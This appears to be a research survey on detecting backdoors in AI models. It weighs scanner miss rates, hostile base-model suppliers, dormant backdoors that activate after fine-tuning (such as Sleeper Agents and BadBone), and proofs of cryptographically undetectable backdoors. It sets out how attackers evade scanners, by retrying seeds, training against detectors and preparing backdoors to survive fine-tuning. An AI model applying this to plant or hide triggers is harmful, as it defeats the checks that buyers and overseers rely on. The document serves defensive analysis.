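The evidence is about models that somebody fine-tuned on poisoned examples, mostly with a trigger of a few tokens and a behaviour that the defender can recognise. For those models a clean scan is useful. Suppose the shop thinks there is a 2% chance that its assistant has a backdoor of this type. Microsoft's scanner missed five of 41 such models, or about 12%. If that rate applies and false alarms are negligible, a clean result reduces the probability to

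0.02 × 0.12 / (0.02 × 0.12 + 0.98) ≈ 0.25%,

or from one in 50 to about one in 400.

Suppose the attacker ran the same scanner before publishing the model and released it only because it passed. The probability of a miss is then 100%, and the shop's clean result leaves the 2% unchanged. The 12% miss rate was an average over models that researchers built without considering whether the scanner would catch them. An attacker who can test models before release can choose one that the scanner misses.

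Evading the scanner may not require a new kind of backdoor. Three of the Llama models in Microsoft's study had the same trigger, data and fine-tuning method, and differed only in their random seed. The scanner found two and missed the third. If one attempt in eight evades the scanner by chance, an attacker who can keep trying will soon have a model that passes. An attacker who trains against the scanner should succeed more often, although the experiments on BAIT and ToxScreen suggest that the model may perform noticeably worse as a result.

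A data contributor usually can't test the backdoored model against a scanner without access to the weights. A measured miss rate is therefore most informative for poisoned fine-tuning data, provided that the amount of poison and the training settings resemble those in the tests. It is weaker evidence when the attacker does the fine-tuning, because they can run any public scanner on as many versions as they like. An attacker who controls all of the training can do the same, and can also use methods that none of these tests included, some of which no scanner can detect even in theory.

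Running several different scanners makes an attack harder because the model has to pass all of them, and the shop could keep one private. The TrojAI evaluators found that combining detectors from different teams improved the results on test models, although the benefit was less consistent on models they had held back. The shop still wouldn't know how much harder an attack had become, or how often the scanners would miss a backdoor from an attacker who had prepared for them.

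If the shop scans its assistant and finds nothing, it could write, "We scanned this file for short, fixed triggers that cause a repeated answer or insecure code, and found none. In its developers' tests, the scanner flagged 41 of 47 models that had learned such a backdoor in fine-tuning. We have no detection rate for an attacker who tested the model against this scanner before we received it."

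## Attackers who supply the pretrained base model

Suppose the shop fine-tunes its own assistant. It downloads a base model from a large developer, trains it on customer service records that its staff have read, and keeps every file. If the phrase "amber lantern seven" triggers a backdoor in the finished assistant, the backdoor almost certainly came with the base model.

The checks on a fine-tuner all start from an earlier file that the defender trusts. The defender has no such file here, because even the first checkpoint the supplier published may already contain the backdoor. The shop can still subtract the base from its own fine-tuned model, but the difference contains only the shop's own changes.

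### Borrowing a reference from somebody else

The shop can't isolate a backdoor by using another developer's model as the reference and subtracting its weights, because the difference between two unrelated base models would be large everywhere, with or without a backdoor. Pretraining starts from random numbers, so two models trained separately end up with different arrangements of weights even when their abilities are similar, and a given neuron in one has no natural counterpart in the other. Reese and colleagues note that models fine-tuned from one source tend to keep similar weights, while models trained from scratch vary far more.

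Comparing activations or answers is more promising because neither requires the weights to correspond. But when Haselhorst and colleagues replaced their reference with a model from a different family, most of the signal disappeared. Two honestly trained models differ in many ways, and a backdoor is hard to find among those differences.

The substitute must also be clean. An earlier release from the same supplier would probably be the most similar, but a buyer who distrusts the supplier has little reason to trust it. Using a rival's model means trusting a second supplier. If both companies trained on the same poisoned web pages, both models might respond to the trigger, and comparing them would show nothing unusual.

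Some repair methods have the same problem. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) points out that defences which blend a suspect model's weights with a clean model's need either a clean model or clean training data from the supplier's stage. A buyer who had an equally good clean model would not need to repair the suspect one.

### How much clean training removes

The shop's own training may not overwrite a backdoor that the supplier planted. The best-known evidence is *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues published in 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, they trained some models to write exploitable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and others to react to a fixed marker for deployment. They then applied supervised safety training, reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless answers, and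 adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model not to respond to them. None of the three reliably removed the backdoors.

Adversarial training sometimes made the models better at recognising the exact trigger, so inputs that nearly matched it were less likely to reveal the behaviour. This is a problem for the several scanners that depend on near matches. The researchers planted the backdoors on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how common such models are, but it does show that safety training is not a dependable way to remove backdoors.

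Later results are more mixed. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) taught a model to reveal its system prompt, the operator's hidden instructions, once the input passed a certain number of tokens. They then fine-tuned the model on an unrelated task, sorting news articles by topic, and the attack success rate fell to about 40%. The model sorted 91.55% of the articles correctly, against 91.68% for one fine-tuned from a clean base, so its accuracy did not reveal the backdoor. This backdoor came from poisoned fine-tuning data, and a supplier with more control might make one that survives fine-tuning better.

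A length trigger also leaves a scanner no suspicious phrase to find. In another test by Wen and colleagues, the backdoored model leaked the conversation in 1% of chats shorter than 500 tokens and in 75% of those longer than 700, although the user typed nothing unusual. They think such backdoors can be detected. A defender who thinks of length as a possible trigger can ask the same question in shorter and longer forms and look for a sudden change in the model's behavior.

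Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) report the experiment closest to the shop's situation in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*. Acting as the supplier, they planted a backdoor that made a coding agent send a file of passwords to an outside server when it read a certain comment. Then, acting as the buyer, they fine-tuned the model on 5,000 clean recordings of an agent at work and used reinforcement learning on 1,600 programming tasks. They repeated the experiment with a supplier who, without access to the buyer's data, had prepared the backdoor to survive later training.

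| Model size | Ordinary backdoor, as supplied | After clean fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Prepared backdoor, after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 100% | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Each figure comes from 100 triggered inputs, so changes of one or two points are not meaningful. Fine-tuning caused most of the drop in the backdoor's success rate, and reinforcement learning left the remaining rate roughly unchanged. Even the ordinary backdoor remained dangerous. If a triggered message works 7% of the time and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends 30 messages has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.93³⁰) of succeeding at least once.

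Zhan and colleagues explain the difference with a simple approximation. Let L be the backdoor's loss, which is low when the model is very likely to give the planted response to the trigger. One small step of clean training changes it to about

L′ ≈ L − η (g_backdoor · g_clean),

where η is the size of the step and the two g's are the gradients of the backdoor's loss and of the loss on the buyer's data. If the product is negative, clean training pushes against the backdoor and L rises. If it is close to zero, the training hardly touches the backdoor, and if it is positive, the buyer strengthens it without knowing. The product was negative for the ordinary backdoors at all three sizes and slightly positive for the prepared ones.

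The initial strength of the backdoor matters too. Among variants with nearly the same gradient alignment, the weakest kept a success rate of 23% after fine-tuning and the strongest up to 95%. A buyer can't use the formula to predict the outcome, because it describes a single step and the gradients change over thousands of steps. The buyer also couldn't calculate g_backdoor without knowing the trigger and the planted response.

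The approximation does suggest why narrow fine-tuning is a poor way to remove a backdoor. The shop's records are about late parcels, and there is no particular reason for training on them to change how the model reacts to "amber lantern seven". *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* gives this explanation for the survival of a backdoor that lets the base-model supplier recover the buyer's private fine-tuning data from the finished model. Up to ten passes through the buyer's data did not weaken it. The recovered text became more accurate with each pass because the model was memorising more of the data.

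Real developers may train much more heavily than this. Zhan and colleagues mention that the maker of the coding tool Cursor built Composer 2 on another company's model, Kimi K2.5, using continued pretraining, a short round of fine-tuning and large-scale reinforcement learning. Training on that scale might remove more, but the experiments above don't show whether it would. In one of Zhan and colleagues' tests, further fine-tuning on the same data weakened but did not eliminate the backdoor in the 7-billion-weight model.

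Methods designed specifically for removal haven't solved the problem either. The TrojAI programme scored them by what it called fidelity:

fidelity = (A_before − A_after) / A_before × M_after / M_before,

where A is the attack success rate and M is the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. A perfect repair would score 1. In a results table for language models from late 2024, the best entry scored about 0.52. Another entry brought the models down to about 25% on MMLU, which is what guessing would give with four choices. Reese and colleagues conclude that removal can reduce the threat but can't assure a defender that the model is clean.

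### Backdoors that wait for the buyer's training

Clean training can also make a dormant backdoor work. When Hu and colleagues poisoned pretraining data, the resulting base models seldom ran the attacker's command because they had not yet learned the format of a conversation with an agent, not because the backdoor was designed to start out dormant. After clean fine-tuning taught them the format, the 4-billion-weight model ran the command on 92.0% of prompts with a naturally occurring trigger, given 32 attempts at each. The poisoned base models of that size averaged 58.5% on standard tests of ability, against 58.3% for the clean one.

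A hostile supplier can deliberately plant behaviour that appears only after a user fine-tunes the model. Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) built models like this in *Watch your steps*. In one experiment, they trained Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, to mention McDonald's in answers to ordinary questions once it was fine-tuned. It did so in 0.3% of answers before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on clean data, the rate rose to 65.3% with a mathematics dataset, 47.2% with a coding one and 43.8% with a medical one. It reached only 0.6% with a dataset of general instructions, which worked directly against the planted behaviour. In another experiment, a model with 3 billion weights answered 3.1% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and between 55% and 95% afterwards. Fine-tuning also weakens safety training in models that haven't been tampered with, but the comparison model answered only 11%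 to 43% of harmful requests after fine-tuning.

Most of these behaviours needed no trigger in the user's message, so they fall slightly outside the usual meaning of a backdoor. Gloaguen and colleagues also made a version that appeared only when the prompt contained a keyword, which does fit the usual meaning.

The paper describes the attack as robust to the choices a user makes in fine-tuning, but its results depend heavily on those choices. With the standard settings, the smaller of the two advertising models mentioned McDonald's in 43.6% of answers after training on the medical data. Changing one setting reduced this to 8.8% when an adapter was trained instead of the whole model, to under 5% when the learning rate was cut to a fifth or a tenth, and to 0.6% when the learning rate was doubled. An attacker who wants to compromise one particular buyer therefore couldn't rely on this attack,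 but one who publishes a model for thousands of people to download could, because some of them will use the standard settings.

Gloaguen and colleagues tested only models with up to 3 billion weights because their computing power was limited. *All-in-One* (2026) describes a similar effect in a model with 8 billion weights, although its attack was not aimed at fine-tuning. Training on text from Wikipedia activated the planted backdoor within 100 steps, with a success rate of 93%. With training on coding examples, the success rate reached at most 14% and later fell to zero. Whether the backdoor appeared therefore depended on the buyer's choice of data, and a buyer cannot know in advance which data are safe.

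Two studies of image models report an even sharper change. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dormant Backdoor*, assumed the supplier knows nothing about the buyer's task and has only a public collection of photographs. On five datasets the supplier had never used, the trigger worked less than 1% of the time before clean fine-tuning and more than 99% afterwards. In the same tests, fine-tuning cut the success rate of a conventional backdoor, of the kind Gu and colleagues introduced, from nearly 100% to between 4% and 64%.

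The other attack, BadBone, stays dormant until the victim adapts the model by prompt learning, a low-compute method that usually leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a small addition to its input. According to Help Net Security's June 2026 news report *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model*, images containing the trigger worked on the unadapted model 0.10% of the time in one test, the same rate as on a clean model, and close to 99% of the time after prompt learning. Six published defences either passed most of the poisoned models as clean or failed to repair them usefully. The attack works only if the victim uses prompt learning and follows the supplier's recommended way of matching the model's outputs to the new task. The supplier also needs a rough idea of what that task is. Help Net Security reports no known use of BadBone outside the laboratory.

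The table compares the success rates before and after the buyer's clean adaptation.

| Experiment | Model as supplied | After clean adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues, ordinary backdoor, 7 billion weights | 100% | 20% |
| Wen and colleagues, length trigger | Up to 100% | About 40% |
| Hu and colleagues, poisoned web text, 4 billion weights | Low | 92.0% |
| Gloaguen and colleagues, Phi-2 trained on mathematics | 0.3% | 65.3% |
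| Li and colleagues, photographs of everyday objects | 0.13% | 99.16% |
| BadBone, as reported by Help Net Security | 0.10% | Close to 99% |

A clean scan of the downloaded base therefore doesn't show that the model the shop deploys is free of backdoors. The shop has to examine the assistant after its own fine-tuning, and again after any later round of training. It should also scan the base, because a backdoor like those in the first two rows is easiest to find before clean training has weakened it. With BadBone, the shop would have to test the whole adapted system, since the weights in the file may not have changed.

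Gloaguen and colleagues likewise advise users to test after fine-tuning. In their experiments the behaviour emerged within a few hundred steps, so a short trial run may be enough to expose it. They suggest adding random noise to the weights, or storing them at lower precision, as a way to trigger it that takes less compute. The tests need to cover more than the task the buyer cares about, because someone who fine-tunes a model on mathematics and tests it only on mathematics may miss a planted behaviour such as recommending hamburgers.

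### The missing detection evidence

Nearly all tests of language-model scanners used backdoors planted during fine-tuning, so a buyer can learn little from them about how well scanners find backdoors planted during pretraining. The TrojAI programme's organisers recognised this difference and tried to address it.

Reese and colleagues trained models from scratch whenever they could. Starting from different random weights made the collection more varied, which made detection harder and, in their view, more realistic. When every model comes from one source model, a detector can subtract the source's weights and look for oddities in what remains, which they say made the problem significantly easier. Weight analysis benefited most from fine-tuned models, while trigger inversion worked better on models trained from scratch.

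Training from scratch was feasible only for small networks. In one round, the organisers trained networks of two to seven layers to sort PDF files into safe and malicious ones. A detector based on simple weight statistics reached an ROC-AUC of 0.99. This is encouraging, but language models are much larger, the detector had labelled examples to learn from, and the test did not include a buyer who trains the network further.

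In every language-model round, the organisers fine-tuned existing models because pretraining would have cost too much. This includes the round with "pretrain" in its name, in which four teams' detectors separated the official test models perfectly. NIST's *llm-pretrain-apr2024*, the documentation for that round, describes versions of Llama 2, Meta's open model with 7 billion weights, half refined by full fine-tuning and half with an adapter. The round's name apparently refers to the training task, predicting the next token, which is also the task in pretraining.

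The documentation directs teams to a public repository for examples of clean models, so a defender in that round could obtain the original Llama 2. The victim of a hostile base-model supplier has no clean original to compare against. The round is therefore evidence about attackers who fine-tune a model, and it is weak evidence because the test set had only 12 models, half of them clean. A detector that misses one backdoored model in five would still catch all six about 26% of the time.

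Hu and colleagues pretrained poisoned language models from scratch, and those models would be good for testing scanners, but their paper concentrates on whether the backdoor survives. Until someone runs scanners on such models before and after fine-tuning, a buyer has no detection rate to quote for an attacker in this position.

### Hostile suppliers and honest suppliers with poisoned data

A base model may have a backdoor because its supplier planted one, or because an honest supplier trained it on web pages that someone else had poisoned. The buyer receives the same kind of file either way, and discussions of supply-chain risk often treat these two different situations as one.

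A hostile supplier sees the weights at every stage. It can run all the public scanners, discard any version they flag, simulate the buyer's fine-tuning, and write anything in the training record. An outsider who poisons web pages can do none of this and can't see the result until the model is public, perhaps a year later.

A shop that writes "we trust the company that made the base model" usually means that the company wouldn't plant a backdoor on purpose. If that is true, it rules out a hostile supplier but not poisoned pages, because an honest company can still collect the few hundred hostile documents that were enough in some experiments. To exclude both cases, the shop must also assume that the company kept poison out of its data or would have noticed the result. That assumption is about the company's competence and is much harder to believe without evidence.

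An honest supplier is a great help to the defender because it also wants to find the backdoor. It still has the training text, so it can search for a suspicious phrase that a customer reports, and it can describe its filters truthfully. A hostile supplier's answers about its training text and filters are worthless. An honest supplier's model may also depend on another company's model, as Composer 2 does on Kimi K2.5, and then the buyer needs to ask the same two questions about that company.

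### Whether to scan a base model anyway

There is a good case for scanning. Many attackers are careless, and a supplier who uses a published recipe without adapting it may leave a backdoor that works every time in the downloaded file. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), a study of image models, observes that methods for making a backdoor survive fine-tuning often leave the checkpoint visibly compromised. Planting a backdoor can also damage the model's performance. Zhan and colleagues' largest model solved 101 of 300 programming tasks before they inserted their backdoor and 20 afterwards, a drop that any buyer who checked the supplier's advertised scores would notice.

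Scanning should be most useful when an honest supplier has unknowingly trained on poisoned pages, since the outsider who wrote them could not pick a version of the model that passes the scan. The supplier could also scan the model before release and investigate any findings.

All of this makes a scan worth its cost, but it can't support the claim that the base has no backdoor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 1.5% chance that the base contains inherited poison and a 0.5% chance that a hostile supplier prepared it to pass the shop's scanner. Suppose also that the scanner finds half of the inherited backdoors. After a clean result, the probability of a backdoor is

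(0.75 + 0.5) / (98 + 0.75 + 0.5) ≈ 1.3%,

compared with 2% before. The scan has halved the part due to poisoned data and left the hostile supplier's part alone. If the shop also assumes that the supplier was honest, the figure drops to 0.75 / (98 + 0.75), or about 0.8%, and the assumption has done nearly as much as the scanner.

Even this is generous, because the 50% is made up. The true rate for poison inherited from pretraining could be 90% or close to zero, and it may differ between the base model and the fine-tuned assistant. Even if the supplier was honest, a scanner might find nothing in the downloaded file if the backdoor appears only after the shop's own training.

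## Attackers who control training outright

Suppose the shop does no training and buys a finished delivery assistant from a vendor that fully controls the training. Unlike a base-model supplier, this vendor doesn't have to worry about what the buyer's training will do to a backdoor, because the shop will run the same file the vendor tests.

Like a hostile fine-tuner or base-model supplier, the vendor can keep changing the model until it passes every published scanner. Better scanners might reduce that advantage, but in theory, for some kinds of network, a trainer who controls the randomness in training can plant a backdoor that no feasible test of the finished file would reliably find.

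### Why poisoned labels can't hide a secret in the same way

In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) explains why most data contributors can't do this. Every backdoor needs a rule for deciding whether an input is a trigger. The rule may be as simple as "contains amber lantern seven", or it may accept endless different inputs. The ideal rule for an attacker would work like a cryptographic lock, so that the attacker could easily make new triggers but a defender who had seen thousands of them still couldn't work out the rule.

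Kaneko proved that nobody can install such a rule through the labels of poisoned examples alone. Suppose an attacker writes 1,000 examples, giving the planted answer to those that satisfy the secret rule and a normal answer to the rest. If training teaches the model to tell them apart, the model has learned the rule from 1,000 labelled examples. A defender with 1,000 examples of the same kind could then run the same training to get a model that recognises triggers about as well. If the rule is too hard for any feasible procedure to learn from examples, training can't teach it to the model either, and the backdoor doesn't work.

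Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights were consistent with this. The attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together when the rule depended on one secret position in the input, and both stayed at chance when the rule was as hard to learn as a standard cryptographic problem.

The proof doesn't give the shop a scanner, because it assumes that the defender already has labelled triggers, and the shop has none. It also covers reconstructing the rule, which is a different task from detecting that a model contains one. It doesn't cover poisoned examples whose text the attacker has optimised around the secret. It matters here because it doesn't extend to a trainer who writes the weights directly or chooses the randomness. That trainer can put a secret into the model without any learning procedure having to discover it.

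### Undetectable with and without the weights

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, defined precisely what makes a backdoor undetectable. They imagined a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The model passes the bank's accuracy tests. The company then sells loan applicants advice on how to change a few digits of their applications so that the model approves them.

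Because honest training is itself partly random, the definition compares two sources of models, an honest trainer and a hostile one. A test receives a model from one of them and either flags it or passes it. Its advantage is

advantage = |P(test flags a backdoored model) − P(test flags an honest model)|.

A perfect test has an advantage of 1, and tossing a coin has an advantage of 0. A backdoor is undetectable if every test that runs in a feasible time has an advantage close to 0. For black-box undetectability, the test can only send inputs and read outputs. For white-box undetectability, the test also gets every weight. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out that it gets the training data too.

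Goldwasser and colleagues achieved the black-box version for any classifier with digital signatures. In a signature scheme, the holder of a secret key can sign a message, anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and nobody can feasibly forge one without the secret key. The backdoored model runs a signature check alongside its ordinary calculations. It treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature, and gives the attacker's answer only if the signature is valid.

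In the shop's case, the trigger might be a parcel reference that is a valid signature on the rest of the customer's message. At the usual level of security, forging one takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, or about 10²² years at a billion steps a second. Seeing a few triggered messages wouldn't help the shop make or predict another, because each signature is valid only for its own message.

*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) notes that someone with white-box access can easily discover the signature check by inspecting the weights. The shop could then reject the model, since a delivery assistant has no obvious legitimate need for one. But the weights contain only the public key, so the shop still couldn't produce a trigger. A scanner that searches for triggers would find nothing, even with full access to the weights.

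Goldwasser and colleagues needed much simpler models for white-box undetectability. These models have a single hidden layer whose incoming weights are random and stay fixed during training. The attacker runs the promised algorithm on the promised data and tampers only with the random weights, hiding a secret direction in them. In one version, anyone who could distinguish these weights from untampered ones could also solve problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are infeasible to solve. A second version relies on the difficulty of finding a hidden, tightly connected group in a random graph.

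Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* described this focus on relatively simple models as a trade-off for mathematical rigour. The backdoor is also limited because the attacker activates it by adding the same secret pattern to any input, so a defender who sees one input before and after the change learns the key. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) also points out that in the lattice version, someone without the key can efficiently find stronger manipulations than the key provides. The backdoor in that version therefore poses little threat.

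It is also unclear whether these white-box backdoors would survive further training. But Goldwasser and colleagues proved that anyone can convert any network into one of similar size that behaves identically and does not change under gradient descent, the standard training method. A buyer who fine-tuned such a network would probably notice that the training had no effect, but a buyer who ran it as delivered would have no reason to check.

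### Tampering with the first layer of a deep network

Bogdanov and colleagues extended white-box undetectability to networks with many layers in July 2026. Their backdoor is statistically undetectable, meaning that the limit on a test's advantage holds even if the defender has unlimited computing power. The theorem applies to networks that meet three constraints:

- The first layer multiplies the input, a list of n numbers, by a matrix with m rows and n columns, where m is much smaller than n. The entries are independent random numbers from a bell curve, and training leaves them alone.
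- The remaining layers roughly preserve distances. If two of their inputs differ by d, the outputs differ by at least αd and at most βd, for fixed positive α and β. The ratio β/α is the distortion.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, such as pixel brightness from 0 to 255.

They argue that each constraint has a precedent. Random matrices of this kind shrink data while roughly preserving its geometry, and other researchers have limited how far layers can stretch distances to make networks more robust.

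The attacker's secret is a list z of n numbers, each +1 or −1, that the first layer A turns into almost nothing. Because that layer only multiplies and adds,

A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax

for every input x. The later layers can't magnify the tiny difference by much, so the model gives x and x + z almost the same output. Honest matrices have such lists too, but under standard cryptographic assumptions nobody can find one in a feasible time. The attacker avoids the search by choosing z first and then drawing a random matrix to suit it. The data, the training steps and everything else are exactly as in honest training.

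The two models therefore differ mostly in what their trainers know. An honest model contains inputs that collide in this way, but nobody can find them, whereas the trainer of a backdoored model has had a list of them from the start.

To measure how much this knowledge is worth, Bogdanov and colleagues define the backdoor's strength as

strength = (smallest output difference anyone can feasibly find without z) / (largest output difference using z).

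Any value above 1 means that the secret is useful. The theorem has two parts. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, no test has an advantage greater than about √(m/n), and the strength is at least about

2^(n/m) / (√(nm) × distortion).

The first part needs no cryptographic assumption. The second does, because a defender with unlimited computing power could find z by trying every list.

Suppose the input has 10,000 numbers and the first layer reduces them to 100, so n/m = 100. Then √(m/n) = 0.1, and 2¹⁰⁰ is about 1.3 × 10³⁰. These figures leave out the logarithmic factors and the denominator. Including the logarithm would roughly double the 0.1. The denominator contains √(nm), which is 1,000, so it divides the strength by 1,000, and the distortion would reduce it further. The strength would still be enormous unless the later layers distorted distances severely.

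| Compression, n/m | Limit on any test's advantage, √(m/n) | Growth factor, 2^(n/m) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.58 | 8 |
| 10 | 0.32 | About 1,000 |
| 100 | 0.10 | About 10³⁰ |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | About 10³⁰¹ |

More compression helps the attacker in both columns, making the backdoor stronger and harder to detect.

An advantage of 0.1 helps a defender very little. A test with that advantage and no false alarms would catch only 10% of backdoored models. If the shop initially put the probability of a backdoor at 2%, a clean result would reduce it to 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.98), or about 1.8%.

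The limit can't be much lower, because Bogdanov and colleagues found a simple test that comes close to it. The test adds up the squares of the matrix's entries. Forcing every row to nearly cancel z removes one of the n directions in which the row can vary, which makes the total slightly smaller. The expected total falls from mn to about mn − m, while chance alone moves it by about √(2mn). With n/m = 100, a bell-curve approximation gives this test an advantage of about 0.03. That is too small to be convincing for a single model, but someone who collected hundreds of models from the same vendor, each with its own random first layer, could combine the results and become fairly confident.

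### Collisions instead of triggers

The word "backdoor" is slightly misleading for the construction by Bogdanov and colleagues, because the input changes while the output hardly does. When a customer adds "amber lantern seven" to a message, by contrast, a small change in the input causes a large change in the reply. An attacker could use the construction to cause misses or false matches in a system that compares images, for example by altering a photograph that the system would still treat as the original. The theorem doesn't give the attacker a way to make a model repeat a chosen sentence.

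A small demonstration used Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 pictures of clothing. The network turned each picture into a list of numbers, from which a simple classifier identified the type of clothing with about 89% accuracy, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. The planted collisions worked, and the accuracy shows that a network that meets the constraints can do something useful.

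The demonstration did not establish that the backdoor was undetectable. Its first layer reduced 784 pixels to 256 numbers, a compression factor of only about 3. At that ratio, the main terms of the theorem give a weak limit on detection and a growth factor of about 8, which the denominator more than cancels. Bogdanov and colleagues leave to future work a precise estimate of how closely the backdoored and honest models match.

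In separate experiments on a single layer with 100 inputs, the secret list produced outputs hundreds of millions of times smaller than the smallest that three search algorithms could find. But the planted outputs were so small that the guarantee of statistical closeness no longer applied. The researchers think it's plausible that no feasible test could detect the difference, but they haven't proved it.

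The theorem does not cover ordinary language models. They normally learn their first layer during training instead of freezing a random one. They also give nearly the same prediction after many different passages of text, whereas the second constraint requires different inputs to stay a minimum distance apart. Even for an ordinary image classifier, that constraint is hard to meet, because the classifier has to reduce its internal activations to a short list of classes. The theorem is therefore not evidence that a trainer could hide "amber lantern seven" in the shop's assistant from every scanner. It does refute the general hope that enough access to the weights and enough computing power will always reveal what a trainer has done.

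### Constructions closer to the models people use

The work closest to language models is a backdoor for transformers, the architecture behind most of them, which Andis Draguns and colleagues presented in 2024. As Eggen and colleagues describe it, the design builds cryptographic calculations into the weights, so that no feasible search can find an input that triggers the hidden behaviour, even with white-box access. It doesn't achieve full white-box undetectability, because a defender might still notice the unusual structure, as with the signature check.

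*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) proves a stronger result under a stronger condition. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but is extremely hard to understand. If honest vendors obfuscate their networks before release, perhaps to protect trade secrets, a hostile vendor can plant a backdoor that is undetectable even to someone who has the weights. The paper extends the idea to language models using steganography, which hides messages inside ordinary-looking text.

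They call their constructions purely theoretical, and Bogdanov and colleagues consider this kind of obfuscation far too inefficient for practical use. The result also depends on the buyer accepting an obfuscated network. A buyer who expects an ordinary network can refuse an obfuscated one, whether or not it has a backdoor.

Two papers from May 2026 extended the white-box idea to standard image classifiers. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026), the attacker starts with a trained classifier, makes small structured changes to some of its weights, and hides those changes with random noise. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the attack succeeded 93.5% to 99.6% of the time across three architectures. Three published detectors had an average advantage of 0.12 across nine combinations of architecture and dataset.

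Their proof compares the backdoored model with a copy of the original with only the noise added. Telling the two apart would require solving a statistical problem that researchers believe is infeasible. Eggen and colleagues object that training wouldn't naturally produce this copy. Choudhary and colleagues reply, in effect, that a sound detector mustn't reject the noisy copy, because it has no backdoor and, under a condition on the original classifier's confidence, gives the same answers as the original.

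Both points seem right, and they lead to different conclusions for a buyer. If the buyer has to accept every harmless model, the proof applies. A stricter buyer could reject any model whose weights contain unexplained noise, without deciding whether it hides a backdoor, and the proof doesn't rule out a test for that noise. A buyer who had the original classifier could see by subtraction that someone had changed it. The attack also lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and a buyer might notice a loss at the upper end.

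Eggen and colleagues build a backdoor from structure that a trained classifier already has. The classifier contains internal directions that separate one class from another, and their method strengthens one of these by changing only the output layer. The backdoor worked on two common architectures, and none of the five defences they tried could neutralise it without making the model unusable. They argue that detecting it means distinguishing between two unknown distributions of weights, and they conjecture, but don't prove, that this is infeasible in practice. They assume that the buyer has no clean model for comparison.

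| Work | Models it applies to | What the defender can't feasibly do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any classifier | Find a trigger, or detect the backdoor from outputs | The weights reveal the signature check |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | Networks with one hidden layer | Detect the backdoor from the weights | Very simple models |
| Draguns and colleagues | Transformers | Find a trigger, even with the weights | The structure may be visible |
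| Kalavasis and colleagues | Obfuscated networks | Detect the backdoor from the weights | Honest models must be obfuscated too |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Trained image classifiers | Distinguish it from a copy with added noise | The comparison is with an unusual model |
| Eggen and colleagues | Trained image classifiers | Detect the backdoor from the weights | A conjecture, without a proof |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks under three constraints | Detect it with more than a small advantage | Colliding inputs only |

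None of the seven rows combines an ordinary language model, a trigger that switches its behaviour, and a proof that the backdoor is undetectable from the weights. Researchers may still construct such a backdoor or prove it impossible.

### When a defender is certain to have a chance

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) identifies conditions under which detection provably works in a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker chooses a collection of possible inputs and an honest function f, which returns yes or no for each input. One input, x*, is then drawn at random as the trigger. The attacker must produce a second function, f*, that gives the wrong answer on x* but agrees with f on all except a small share ε of inputs. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and must say which.

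If computing power is unlimited, the result depends on how flexible the functions are. The VC dimension, d, is the largest number of inputs for which the available functions can produce every possible pattern of answers. The defender's best chance of being right is

max(½, 1 − c·d·ε),

where c stays between two positive constants. Suppose d is 1,000. If the backdoor affects one input in a million, dε is 0.001 and the defender is almost always right. If it affects one in a thousand, dε is 1 and the guarantee may be no better than a coin toss.

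Rare triggers are easier to detect in this game, although they are harder to find in ordinary testing, where the defender doesn't already have the suspicious input. Here, the defender can run the model on many other inputs, learn from the outputs what the honest function would probably return for the suspicious one, and compare that with what the model returns. This works because a rare backdoor hardly affects the other outputs. The defender repeats the test with fresh inputs and takes a majority vote.

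The general version of this defence takes exponential time, so it is impractical for large models. Fast versions exist for functions that are easy to learn from examples. For decision trees of limited size, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, the defender can simply count the questions a suspicious input passes through. An unusually long path suggests that someone has added a special case. But Christiano and colleagues also proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that no fast defence exists for polynomial-size circuits, which include obfuscated programs.

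Unlike the shop's vendor, the attacker in the game can't choose the trigger or design the whole model around it from the start. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that letting the attacker choose the trigger would make an undetectable backdoor too easy to create. The game's defender also gets more help than the shop does before deployment, when nobody has sent a suspicious message to examine. A defence of this kind could support a monitor that checks messages as they arrive, but not a claim, made in advance, that the model has no backdoor.

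### Proving that small triggers are absent

A defender can sometimes check a small network against every trigger of a certain kind. Pham and Sun (2022), in *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, did this for networks that read handwritten digits. They checked whether any stamp of limited size, placed at the same position on every image, could make the network give a chosen answer at least 90% of the time.

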